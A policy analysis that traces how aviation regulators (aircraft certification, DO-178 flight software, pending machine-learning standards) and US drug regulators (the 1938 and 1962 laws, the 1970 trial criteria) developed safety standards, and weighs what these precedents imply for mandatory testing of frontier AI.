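Even good tests need replacing often because models improve quickly. Anthropic did not run its automated tests of AI research skills on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the highest human scores on many of them. It instead relied heavily on whether the model seemed close to replacing senior researchers in daily work. This is more realistic than a benchmark but much harder for an outsider to repeat.

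## Aviation: from the first certificates to software and machine learning

Aviation regulators have had to build safety standards for a new technology at least three times: for whole aircraft from 1926, for the software inside them from 1980, and for machine learning since 2019. The first two efforts produced usable rules in less than two years, though the rules took much longer to become good. The third has not yet produced a standard.

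### Certifying aircraft, 1926 to 1970

In the early 1920s the United States had no federal licences for aeroplanes or pilots. Travelling stunt pilots sold rides in war-surplus planes, and their crashes put off passengers, investors and insurers. Industry leaders concluded that commercial aviation could not grow without federal safety rules and lobbied for them. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. It made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft as airworthy, and writing and enforcing air traffic rules.

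The department's new Aeronautics Branch consulted the industry and put the first Air Commerce Regulations into force on 31 December 1926, seven months after the law. Owners and pilots had until the spring to apply for licences and could keep flying while they waited. On 29 March 1927 the Branch issued the first type certificate, for the Buhl Airster, a three-seat open biplane. A type certificate approves a design, and each aircraft built to that design needs its own certificate.

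Binding rules began within a year of the law. The government itself wrote the technical requirements into the regulations, so there was no delay between publishing a standard and enforcing it.

These early checks missed a good deal. In March 1931 a Fokker F-10A airliner, a certified type, lost a wing over Kansas, and all eight people on board died, including the football coach Knute Rockne. Suspicion fell on the glued joints of the wooden wing, which mechanics could not inspect without removing the plywood skin. The Aeronautics Branch grounded the type that May until operators had inspected the wings. Certification had not ensured that the wing would stay sound in service, but the law gave a regulator the power to act once the problem appeared.

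The institutions also needed correcting. After a 1935 crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting, the Commerce Department's aviation bureau investigated and blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the bureau's own navigation aids. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved safety regulation to a new independent authority, with a separate board to investigate accidents. In 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt divided the work again between one body that wrote the safety rules and another that applied them.

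On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The collision exposed a gap in air traffic control, since pilots outside the controlled airways had to watch for other aircraft themselves. Congress paid for better equipment, but collisions between airliners and military jets followed in the spring of 1958. The Federal Aviation Act, which President Dwight Eisenhower signed that August, gave a single agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the power to write safety rules, certify aircraft and manage airspace for civil and military traffic.

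When aircraft certification became mature is a matter of judgement. It was arguably mature by 1958, when it had written procedures, trained inspectors and decades of accident investigations to learn from. A stronger candidate is 1970, when the FAA began to require designers of large airliners to show that any system failure that would prevent safe flight and landing was "extremely improbable". They therefore had to analyse possible failures, alone and in combination, across the whole aircraft. Maturity thus came about 32 or 43 years after the first regulations. The FAA was still refining its requirements in August 2024, when a rule recorded in its *N 8110.120* standardised the criteria for these safety assessments.

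### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Regulators later put a number on "extremely improbable": less than one failure per billion flight hours. European guidance on the rule explains where the figure comes from. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. A new design should do no worse, so all its system failures together should cause less than one serious accident in ten million hours. Officials then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them:

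10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. Regulators could set a useful limit without a complete theory of how aircraft fail, but they needed decades of accident statistics.

Engineers can often show by calculation that a hardware design meets the target. Suppose a valve fails once in 100,000 hours. If two such valves fail independently and either one can do the job, both should fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Software is harder to assess this way because its failures come from mistakes rather than wear. A mistake is there from the start, in every copy, and causes a failure when an unusual situation exposes it.

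Testing would take too long to show that a system's failure rate is below one in a billion hours. By the 3/p rule for trials without failures, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years on one computer running day and night. Ten thousand computers would need 34 years, and if one failed, engineers would have to fix the fault and restart the count. A fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 200 years to accumulate the hours.

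Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA set out the full argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined ways engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests, including the reliability growth model. With this model, testers record each failure, fix the fault behind it, and fit a curve to the lengthening intervals between failures to predict how reliable the program will become. But the faults that matter most at this level might each appear once in hundreds of millions of hours. Testers will not have seen them, so the curve is based on data about much more common faults.

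The other hope was redundancy, in which several teams write the same program separately and the aircraft follows the majority. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, they will fail together only once in ten billion hours. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986 that 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. If just one in a thousand of each program's failures is shared, the pair fails together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. Measuring such a small overlap would take about as much testing as measuring the final system's failure rate directly.

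Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that, without other evidence, a program that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again. A thousand hours without failure are therefore a reason to expect roughly another thousand, far fewer than a billion.

This argument is about what statistics can establish. It does not show that flight software is unsafe, and it does not rule out other evidence, such as a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. But it means that a regulator who insisted on test results alone could never approve the software that flies a modern airliner.

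### How DO-178 became the standard for flight software

Regulators instead chose to control how companies write and check software. In May 1980 RTCA, an American body in which industry and government experts develop aviation standards, set up a committee on digital avionics. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, had almost finished its own document but held it back so that both could publish the same text. RTCA published DO-178 in January 1982, 20 months after the committee began.

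The FAA recognised DO-178 in an advisory circular the same year. As with Europe's harmonised standards, companies may use another method if they can justify it, but in practice nearly everyone follows DO-178. The same arrangement applies to the current edition, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept that edition, so manufacturers don't have to prove the same thing twice.

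The amount of work DO-178 requires depends on what would happen if the software failed. The limits in the third column apply to failures of aircraft systems as a whole. DO-178 does not require anyone to estimate a failure rate for the software.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Objectives in the 2011 edition | How far tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
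| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 | Every condition shown to affect the outcome |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | None | 0 | No set amount |

An objective is something the developer must show, for example that every piece of code traces to a written requirement and that tests cover each requirement. At level A, someone other than the author must check 30 of the 71 objectives.

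A program might allow an aircraft's thrust reversers to open only if the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight and the throttle is at idle. At level A, the tests must show that each condition affects the result by itself. Three tests are enough. The reversers should open when both conditions are true and stay shut in the two tests where only one is true. If a programmer had left out the throttle check, the test with the wheels carrying the weight but the throttle not at idle would reveal it. The tracing also runs from code back to requirements, because a line of code with no requirement behind it might do something nobody intended.

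RTCA revised the standard in 1985, after companies had used it to certify aircraft, and rewrote it in December 1992. The early editions described good practice in fairly general terms. The 1992 edition introduced the five levels and listed the objectives for each, so different inspectors could ask for the same evidence. The December 2011 edition kept that structure and came with supplements on newer techniques, including one that lets developers replace some tests with mathematical proofs. The FAA took 19 months to recognise it.

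On this record, the most reasonable date for maturity is 1992, nearly 11 years after the first edition. The link to safety in use is the weakest of the four marks, because no controlled study has shown that software written to level A fails less often than software written to level C. The evidence is mainly that airliners have flown a very large number of hours with such software, and coding errors have very rarely contributed to serious accidents.

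Software can also meet every DO-178 objective and still contribute to a crash, because the standard mainly controls whether a program meets its requirements. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway with one main wheel touching down well before the other. The software was designed to keep the braking systems from working in the air. It worked as specified, but it delayed braking for several seconds because it had not yet detected a landing. The aircraft ran off the runway and two people died.

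The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, involved a similar failure on a larger scale. A flight-control program repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, so its engineers rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic. Even a mature standard therefore depends on someone judging the hazard correctly at the beginning. The FAA had delegated much of the review to Boeing employees, a long-standing practice because the agency has never had enough engineers to check everything itself. Congress tightened the process in 2020. Among other changes, the FAA must now check at several milestones whether a system has changed so much during certification that it counts as new or unusual.

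### Why machine learning does not fit

DO-178 depends on engineers writing down software's behaviour as requirements and turning those requirements into code. To build a neural network, they instead choose examples, and training adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the network's outputs match the examples. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* concludes that existing software guidance is inadequate because nobody can trace those numbers back to a requirement.

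The rules on test coverage also stop being useful for neural networks. In ordinary code, an instruction that no test has reached is a warning that some behaviour is untested. But every input to a neural network passes through all the neurons to some degree, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing about how the network will respond to the next input.

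SAE International, an American engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019, with members from industry, universities and regulators. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), is a 61-page statement of concerns that explains why existing methods fall short and what a new standard would need. A 25-page taxonomy followed in December 2024.

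The standard itself, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, is taking longer. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report that a first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments to answer, and give June 2026 as the target for publication. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. The new date may only mean "this year", since the same page gives 31 December 2020 for the statement of concerns, which came out the following April. The committee next meets on 7 December 2026. Three supporting documents, including worked examples of applying the standard, have a target of June 2027.

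The first edition will also be narrow. It covers networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before installation in an aircraft. It applies only up to level C, so manufacturers cannot use it for functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. SAE International and EUROCAE have left cybersecurity and human factors to separate documents. A second edition is to add techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

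The ceiling at level C makes sense statistically. With a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours, about 300,000 hours without a failure give 95% confidence that the system meets it. A hundred computers could simulate those hours in about four months, though the simulated flights would have to resemble real ones. At level A the same test would take 10,000 times as long, and there is not yet an accepted way to replace the missing test hours with evidence about how a neural network was built.

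### What the regulators are doing in the meantime

EASA has tried to write the general rules first. It published an AI roadmap in 2020 and a second version in May 2023. Between the two, it published a paper on systems that assist people, which it extended in March 2024 to cover systems that share tasks with people. A draft third edition, on advanced automation with little or no human intervention, came out in June 2026, and EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. These papers explain what evidence EASA expects, so that companies can apply for approval before formal rules exist. For example, a developer must document where its training data came from, test the network on separate data that reflect real operations, and put a measurable bound on how much worse it may perform in new conditions.

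The EU's AI Act has added a legal reason to hurry. It took effect on 1 August 2024 and requires EU aviation rules to take account of its requirements for high-risk AI. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules, which cover systems that assist or cooperate with people (EASA, 2026). The comment period ended in March, and EASA had still not published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is meant to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that it would follow in 2026, but it had not appeared by the time of Ryan's article. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's main worry about ED-324 is that it may come too late to support these rules.

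The FAA started later and has worked from individual projects. In 2022, an advisory committee recommended that the agency begin work on AI assurance. The FAA hired a chief scientific adviser on the subject that June and began writing its roadmap in May 2023, according to the adviser, Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*. The agency uses "issue papers", in which it agrees with one company on what evidence will be enough for one product. When several projects have produced similar answers, it plans to turn them into general guidance.

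Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company chose this function because little could go wrong, since it is at level D and the pilot can ignore the suggestion. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and procedure, and test results on its accuracy and reliability. The two sides then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved the issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, consider this case proof that the existing process can handle machine learning. It is good evidence for advisory functions, but much weaker evidence for functions that control the aircraft.

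The two regulators also disagree about what the new standard should examine. The FAA objects that ED-324 concentrates on the development process and doesn't examine the finished network enough. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and then show that the installed system meets them. EASA asks for similar measurements in its papers but puts more weight on the training process and data. The FAA's position partly reverses aviation's approach to software, which relied on process rules because tests of the finished product could not prove enough. But even careful training may produce a network with a flaw that nobody can see, whereas careful programming can be checked step by step.

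In 2024 the FAA estimated that internationally agreed methods for the most critical uses "might be possible in three to five years", or between 2027 and 2029, if government and industry concentrated on the research. The estimate covers only networks that no longer change. For systems that keep learning in service, the agency expected to remain at an early stage of research for more than three years. It planned position papers on specific uses for early 2026 but gave no date for formal guidance. EASA has been more willing to forecast, and its roadmap projects fully autonomous airliners around 2050, according to Weitering (2024) in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*.

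The hardest question is how to certify AI with confidence for uses such as autonomous flight control, and there is no sign yet that an answer is close. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, still describes this as uncertain.

| | Time to first standard | Time to binding use | Time to maturity |
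|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification | May to December 1926: 7 months | Immediate; first type certificate 3 months later | 1926 to 1970: 43 years (32 if 1958 counts) |
| Airborne software | May 1980 to January 1982: 20 months | Under a year | 1982 to 1992: 11 years |
| Machine learning in aircraft | 2019 to December 2026: 7 years, unfinished | Not yet begun | Not yet begun |

### What aviation offers each side

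Those who want mandatory testing of frontier AI now can cite the 1926 aviation law as a precedent. The first certificates were a poor guide to whether a wing would last, but they brought designers, inspectors and accident reports into one system that could improve. If Congress had waited for the methods of 1970, passengers would have flown for more than four decades without any federal check. The aviation industry wanted the law, much as Amodei now asks for rules that would cover Anthropic. DO-178 also weakens the claim that a regulator can do nothing until tests are conclusive. No test could show that flight software met the target, so regulators asked for evidence about how companies had built it. Feakins and colleagues want the same kind of evidence from AI developers.

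Their opponents have the stronger argument on machine learning. Few industries know more about writing safety standards than aviation, and regulators have taken part in the committee's work. The networks in question are fixed and usually have one narrow task, whereas a frontier model may both write software and answer medical questions. Yet after seven years the committee has still not published a standard, and the first edition will exclude every function on which lives most directly depend. DO-178 was written quickly partly because it could draw on what good software teams already did. For neural networks, the committee has had to work out much of that practice while writing the standard.

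When aviation has no standard for a new system, a manufacturer that cannot show the system is safe may not install it in a certified aircraft. The manufacturer loses time, but passengers are no worse off. In frontier AI, a developer can usually release a model while researchers are still arguing about the tests. Supporters of early regulation could reasonably conclude that AI needs aviation's default, which bars a system until it is shown to be safe, more than it needs aviation's standards. Critics see that default as the main danger, because a regulator with no agreed test could hold back a useful model for years. One possible compromise is the approach in the FAA's issue papers, where officials and a developer agree on the evidence for one product at a time. This has worked for a program that recommends a cruising altitude, which a pilot can overrule.

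## Medicines: legal duties that came before the test methods

American drug law has the same default as aviation, and a company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has cleared it. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that new medicines were safe, and in 1962 that they were effective, but neither law specified the tests. After the 1962 law, companies waited more than seven years for a valid regulation describing the evidence they needed.

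### From honest labels to proof of safety

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 let the government prosecute the makers of adulterated or mislabelled drugs and seize the goods, but only once the drugs were on the market. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act prohibited false statements about what a drug contained but not false claims about what it treated, according to a chronology by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress banned fraudulent therapeutic claims in 1912, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

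In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting, poisonous solvent. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but no law required it to check for toxicity. The FDA counts 107 deaths, many of them of children, while *Elixirs, diluents*, a medical history of the disaster, counts 105. Inspectors could seize the remaining stock only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

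A replacement for the 1906 act had already stalled in Congress. By 1937 legislators had settled most of their disagreements, as Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, and the poisonings hastened the final vote. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938. Before selling a new drug, a manufacturer now had to send the FDA evidence that it was safe, including "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". FDA scientists had to work out what that phrase meant for each drug. Companies filed more than 1,200 applications in the first year, according to PharmTech, a trade magazine. An application took effect automatically after a fixed period unless the agency objected.

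### The streptomycin trial

Showing that a drug works is hard because many patients recover without treatment and others feel better just because a doctor has given them something. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial that became the model for separating a drug's effect from other causes of improvement.

The drug was streptomycin, a new antibiotic for tuberculosis. Britain had too little of it to treat everyone, which made it easier to justify withholding it from some patients. The trial enrolled 107 people, mostly young adults, with a severe form of the disease in both lungs, for which the usual treatment was bed rest. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill used random numbers to assign 55 of them to streptomycin with bed rest and 52 to bed rest alone. Sealed envelopes hid each assignment until a patient had joined, so doctors could not steer healthier patients towards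 the drug. The specialists who read the chest X-rays did not know which patients had received streptomycin.

After six months, 4 of the 55 treated patients had died, compared with 14 of the other 52. Chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in a hundred. The result was easy to interpret because the patients shared a diagnosis, the treated group received a fixed daily dose, and anyone could count deaths. But the six-month result was incomplete. Five years later, 32 of the treated patients and 35 of the others had died. The gap had narrowed largely because the bacteria had become resistant to the drug.

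Researchers now had a method that they could apply to almost any drug, and it was more than a decade old when the US Congress took up drug effectiveness in the early 1960s. In 1983 *The Impact of Randomized Clinical Trials on Health Policy and Medical Practice*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, described randomized clinical trials as the highest quality of evidence on medical treatments.

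### What Congress asked for in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee was investigating drug prices when it began to ask whether the drugs worked. In *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware later reviewed the testimony the subcommittee had heard. Charles May, a professor of paediatrics, pointed out that doctors had kept their faith in leeches for hundreds of years because they relied on their own impressions. Harry Dowling, a professor of medicine, explained the placebo effect and the need to compare groups of patients. Eugene Beesley, who ran Eli Lilly and chaired the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, agreed that companies should have to show that a drug did what they claimed.

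Thalidomide gave the bill its momentum. A German company had sold the drug as a sedative from 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness before doctors discovered that it damaged unborn children. More than 10,000 babies were born with deformities. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to clear the drug without better evidence of its safety. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, but Congress used the opportunity to require proof of effectiveness as well as safety, in amendments that President John F. Kennedy signed on 10 October 1962. The amendments also required the FDA to approve each application explicitly.

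The amendments required "substantial evidence" that a drug would have the effect its label claimed. Congress defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug worked. The Senate committee had considered a stricter test, under which most experts would have to agree. It rejected that test because specialists often disagree about drugs, and it thought a company with good studies should not lose its claim just because most experts were unconvinced. But the statute did not define "adequate" or "well-controlled", so it left open whether a study needed a placebo group or random assignment.

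The FDA issued regulations under the amendments in June 1963, but they did not describe the evidence it would accept until six years later. In *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association v. Finch* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware documented the resulting confusion. At meetings with the industry in 1963 and 1964, FDA officials promised to consider well-documented clinical experience when they judged older drugs. A 1964 advertising rule accepted the same kind of evidence. In July 1969 a study group reported that companies were unsure what the FDA required and that requirements varied between divisions of its medical bureau.

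New drugs still needed approval throughout this period, and officials decided case by case. Some economists think the new requirements had serious drawbacks for the public. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Later researchers disputed how much of the fall the law had caused, because new drugs also became scarcer in Britain, which had not made the same change.

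### The review of drugs already on sale

The amendments also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. There were 9,457 such applications, of which about 4,000 were still in use, according to the Supreme Court's 1973 opinion in Weinberger v. Hynson (FindLaw). Manufacturers had two years to gather evidence of effectiveness before the FDA could withdraw an approval for lack of it. The agency was struggling to keep up with new applications, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences and its research council to review the older drugs.

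The academy recruited 180 specialists for 30 panels of six, each covering a field such as anaesthesia or skin disease. An order of 9 July 1966 gave each manufacturer 60 days to submit its labels, five to ten key publications and any unpublished data (reproduced in National Academy of Sciences, *Federal Register Announcement of 9 July, 1966*). The panels also drew on FDA files and on literature their members knew (National Academy of Sciences, *The Drug Efficacy Study of the National Research Council*). They judged every claim for a drug separately, including each condition it was sold to treat.

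A panel could rate a claim effective, probably effective, possibly effective or ineffective. During the review the panels added a rating for drugs that worked but had better or safer alternatives, and another for mixtures in which some ingredient contributed nothing. The guidelines let members rely on their own experience as well as published studies. This allowed the panels to finish in about three years, with a final report in 1969, but a rating of "effective" did not necessarily mean that anyone had run a controlled trial.

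The panels evaluated about 16,500 claims, or roughly 550 per six-member panel. They found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence and that only 434 drugs were effective for every use on the label. Yet they rated only about 7% of the drugs ineffective outright. For most of the rest, at least some of the claims lacked enough evidence.

Edward Freis, who chaired one of the two panels on heart drugs, wrote in *Cardiovascular Drugs* (1970) that well-designed controlled trials did not exist for several categories of drug, and that manufacturers often supported their claims with a few testimonials. Treatments for angina, a chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, were especially difficult to test. In one careful trial, only about a quarter of the patients referred were suitable, because the others had pain from another cause, had too few attacks or could not keep records. Half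 of those who took a placebo had fewer attacks during the first two to four months, and none of the long-acting pills tested did better.

Researchers could also record heart tracings during exercise, which were more objective than a patient's diary, but Freis warned that a better tracing did not guarantee fewer attacks. He recommended a trial across several clinics in which researchers would observe patients for months before random assignment, to identify unreliable patients and measure how often attacks normally occurred. By contrast, the panels found good or excellent evidence for many blood-pressure drugs and diuretics. A doctor can measure blood pressure in a minute, while the frequency of angina attacks varies with the season and the patient's mood.

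Acting on the findings took far longer than producing them. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists final decisions as late as April 2022, 56 years after the review began, and six proceedings that remain open, including one on amphetamines. The agency lets drugs stay on the market while their proceedings continue.

### The regulation of 1970

The FDA first tried to remove some of the weakest products without a general rule, but in 1969 two courts stopped it from withdrawing combination antibiotics until the agency had ruled on the manufacturers' objections. On 19 September that year the FDA published criteria for an adequate and well-controlled study, effective immediately, and refused a hearing to any company that could not show it had such studies.

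The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, whose members made more than 90% of the country's prescription drugs, sued. On 16 January 1970 the Delaware court struck the regulation down because the FDA had not given the public a chance to comment. The agency proposed a similar version in February and received comments from two trade associations, fifteen companies and one professor of pharmacology. It issued the final regulation on 8 May.

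The regulation set five requirements for a study:

1. It must have a clear objective.
2. Its patients must actually have the condition. Researchers must assign them to groups in a way that limits bias, and the groups must be similar in respects such as age and severity of illness.
3. The report must explain how researchers observed and recorded the results, and how they limited bias among patients and observers.
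4. It must compare the drug with a placebo, another active drug, no treatment or, in some cases, records of earlier patients.
5. It must summarise the methods of analysis, including any statistics.

Isolated case reports no longer counted as evidence, and less rigorous studies could only support better ones. The regulation did not require random assignment, and officials could waive criteria that did not suit a particular drug. It also did not specify how effective a drug had to be. A company could meet all five requirements and still run a bad study, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware acknowledged when it upheld the regulation in October 1970. The court regarded the criteria as the minimum for a study to have any chance of producing a meaningful result.

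The industry's arguments suggest that science was not the main cause of the delay. The manufacturers' association told the FDA that there was "very little dispute" about the principles as guidelines for current and future trials. It objected mainly to applying them to old drugs, and warned that there were too few trained investigators to retest thousands of products. The academy's final report partly supported that warning, attributing missing evidence to companies' difficulty finding clinical facilities and experienced researchers.

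Even after 1970, people could disagree about whether a study met the criteria. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning sold a drug for preventing miscarriage and premature labour. The FDA had considered its studies poorly controlled but had to allow the drug onto the market because, before 1962, it could judge drugs only on safety. For the academy's review, the company submitted a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. In 1973 the Supreme Court (opinion on FindLaw) accepted the FDA's criteria and its power to refuse pointless hearings. The justices disagreed about the company's evidence, but a majority decided it was enough to justify a hearing.

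### Rules for running the studies

The 1970 criteria did little to ensure that researchers had done what they reported. In the mid-1970s FDA inspectors found serious problems in animal safety studies, including invented data at Industrial Bio-Test, one of the largest American testing laboratories. In response, the agency issued rules on good laboratory practice in December 1978, 40 years after companies began submitting safety studies to it. The rules took effect the following June. They require each study to have a written plan and a named director, a separate quality unit to inspect the work, and the laboratory to keep its records and specimens so that an inspector can reconstruct what happened.

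Trials on people needed similar rules. In 1981 the FDA issued regulations on patients' consent and on the ethics boards that review trials. Regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan completed a common guideline for good clinical practice in 1996. It assigns duties to the company paying for a trial, the doctors running it and the ethics board, and it sets out how to monitor the data. A trial that follows it in one region can support an application for approval in another. A third version, completed in January 2025, puts more emphasis on matching the amount of checking to each trial's risks.

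The 1996 guideline best marks when the standard became mature. The 1970 criteria were a written procedure, and trials had always measured what happened to patients, which is about as directly as a test can measure benefit and harm. But the criteria did not ensure that outsiders could rely on the data. Someone who considered the American rules sufficient could choose 1981 instead, which would shorten the time to maturity from 26 years to 11.

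| Duration | Dates | Time from the 1962 law to the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first standard | October 1962 to May 1970: 7½ years | 7½ years |
| Time to binding use | None; the regulation took effect on publication | 7½ years |
| Time to maturity | May 1970 to May 1996: 26 years | 33½ years |

If the September 1969 version, which the court struck down, counts as the first standard, the time to first standard falls to just under seven years and the time to binding use becomes about eight months.

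### The argument over an FDA for AI

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said that new AI models might have to be proven safe before release "just like an FDA drug" (*White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). The order President Trump signed in June ruled out compulsory licensing, but the idea still has supporters, including Michael Posner of New York University and the think tank Third Way, which wants the government to block models that fail a safety review.

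Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in the 2024 paper "An FDA for AI?". They define approval regulation as licensing that depends at least partly on a required minimum of experiments. They argue that simply copying it would be a poor fit for frontier AI.

One difficulty is defining the product. A drug application covers a particular compound for particular uses, whereas a developer can adjust a model after release and its customers can build other products on it. Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. A drug trial can be designed around known dangers, such as liver damage, but people do not agree on which harms from AI to look for or how likely they are. The risks may also spread from one system or user to others, while most of a drug's side effects fall on the people who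 take it. Finally, responsibility is divided among those who train, adapt and deploy a model, so it is unclear who should apply for approval. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, and they expect better evaluations and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to reduce some of these problems.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a report that draws on their work, is more favourable to approval. It recommends that governments seriously consider an approval regime and sets out preparations they should pursue before applying one to frontier models. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that Congress could leave the detailed rules to an agency, which could revise them as the technology changed. The paper would also have developers start making their safety case before they begin to build a model. Similarly, drug companies already need the FDA's permission to begin testing a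 new drug on people.

Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that compulsory review could start narrowly, with cybersecurity, where tests give clear results, while researchers work on harms that are harder to measure. It concedes that a compound with a known formula is easier to test than a model whose behaviour depends on its users and the systems it connects to.

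The academy's review offers some support for this position. The same experts, working under the same law, found good evidence for many blood-pressure drugs and almost none for the long-acting angina pills. Effects that were easy to measure had reliable evidence years earlier. But the comparison also shows the danger of choosing a test because it is convenient, since a heart tracing was easier to measure than angina attacks but could not show whether patients would have fewer attacks.

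The Cato Institute (2026) worries instead that an AI version of the FDA would probably punish companies the government disliked. This danger is greater when the criteria are vague, because a hostile official can always find that the evidence falls short. The courts gave drug companies some protection by making the FDA consult the public on its criteria and by reviewing its refusals to grant hearings. But those cases took years, and a frontier model may be obsolete sooner.

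### Patients, doses and outcomes

An experiment OpenAI published in January 2024 shows how far researchers can copy a drug trial. The company recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Participants answered questions about the steps in creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers' accuracy out of 10. On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

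The participants took the place of patients in a medicine trial. Patients who volunteer for a tuberculosis trial are reasonably similar to others with the disease, because the bacteria behave similarly in both groups. Volunteers in a test of weapons knowledge may differ greatly from people who want to cause harm, who could be more persistent or already have laboratory help. Nobody can recruit a representative sample of such people. The problem is smaller in tests of ordinary uses, such as giving medical advice to the public, because researchers can recruit the people who would use the model.

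Researchers can measure the "dose" in an AI trial in hours of access, tokens or attempts. Freis wanted drug trials to compare several doses and report how many patients benefited or suffered at each, and an AI trial could do the same with different computing budgets. An upper limit is harder to set for AI. A drug's label sets a maximum dose, and taking much more is usually toxic to the user, but a determined user of an AI model can keep paying for more attempts, and someone with a copy of its weights can also retrain it. A safe result at one budget is therefore weak evidence of safety at a budget a hundred times larger.

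The comparison is weakest on outcomes. The streptomycin researchers counted deaths, whereas OpenAI's graders scored written answers. A good answer may not lead to a working weapon, and researchers could not ethically run an experiment to check. Like the heart tracings, the scores are a substitute for the result that matters. Heart researchers could run longer trials to see whether better tracings meant fewer heart attacks, but researchers studying catastrophic misuse have almost no real cases to compare with their scores.

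Drug regulators also weigh harm against benefit, which is why they approve cancer treatments that make patients very ill. The AI Now Institute (2024) points out that there is no agreement on what would count as effectiveness for AI, and little clear evidence of the specific benefits a regulator would need to weigh. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so judging every claim separately, as the academy did, would take far too long. The approach is more practical when a product has a stated purpose. *Certified Safe* notes that by May 2024 the FDA had cleared more than 800 medical devices that use AI. A program that looks for tumours in scans, for example, has a defined group of patients and an answer that doctors can check.

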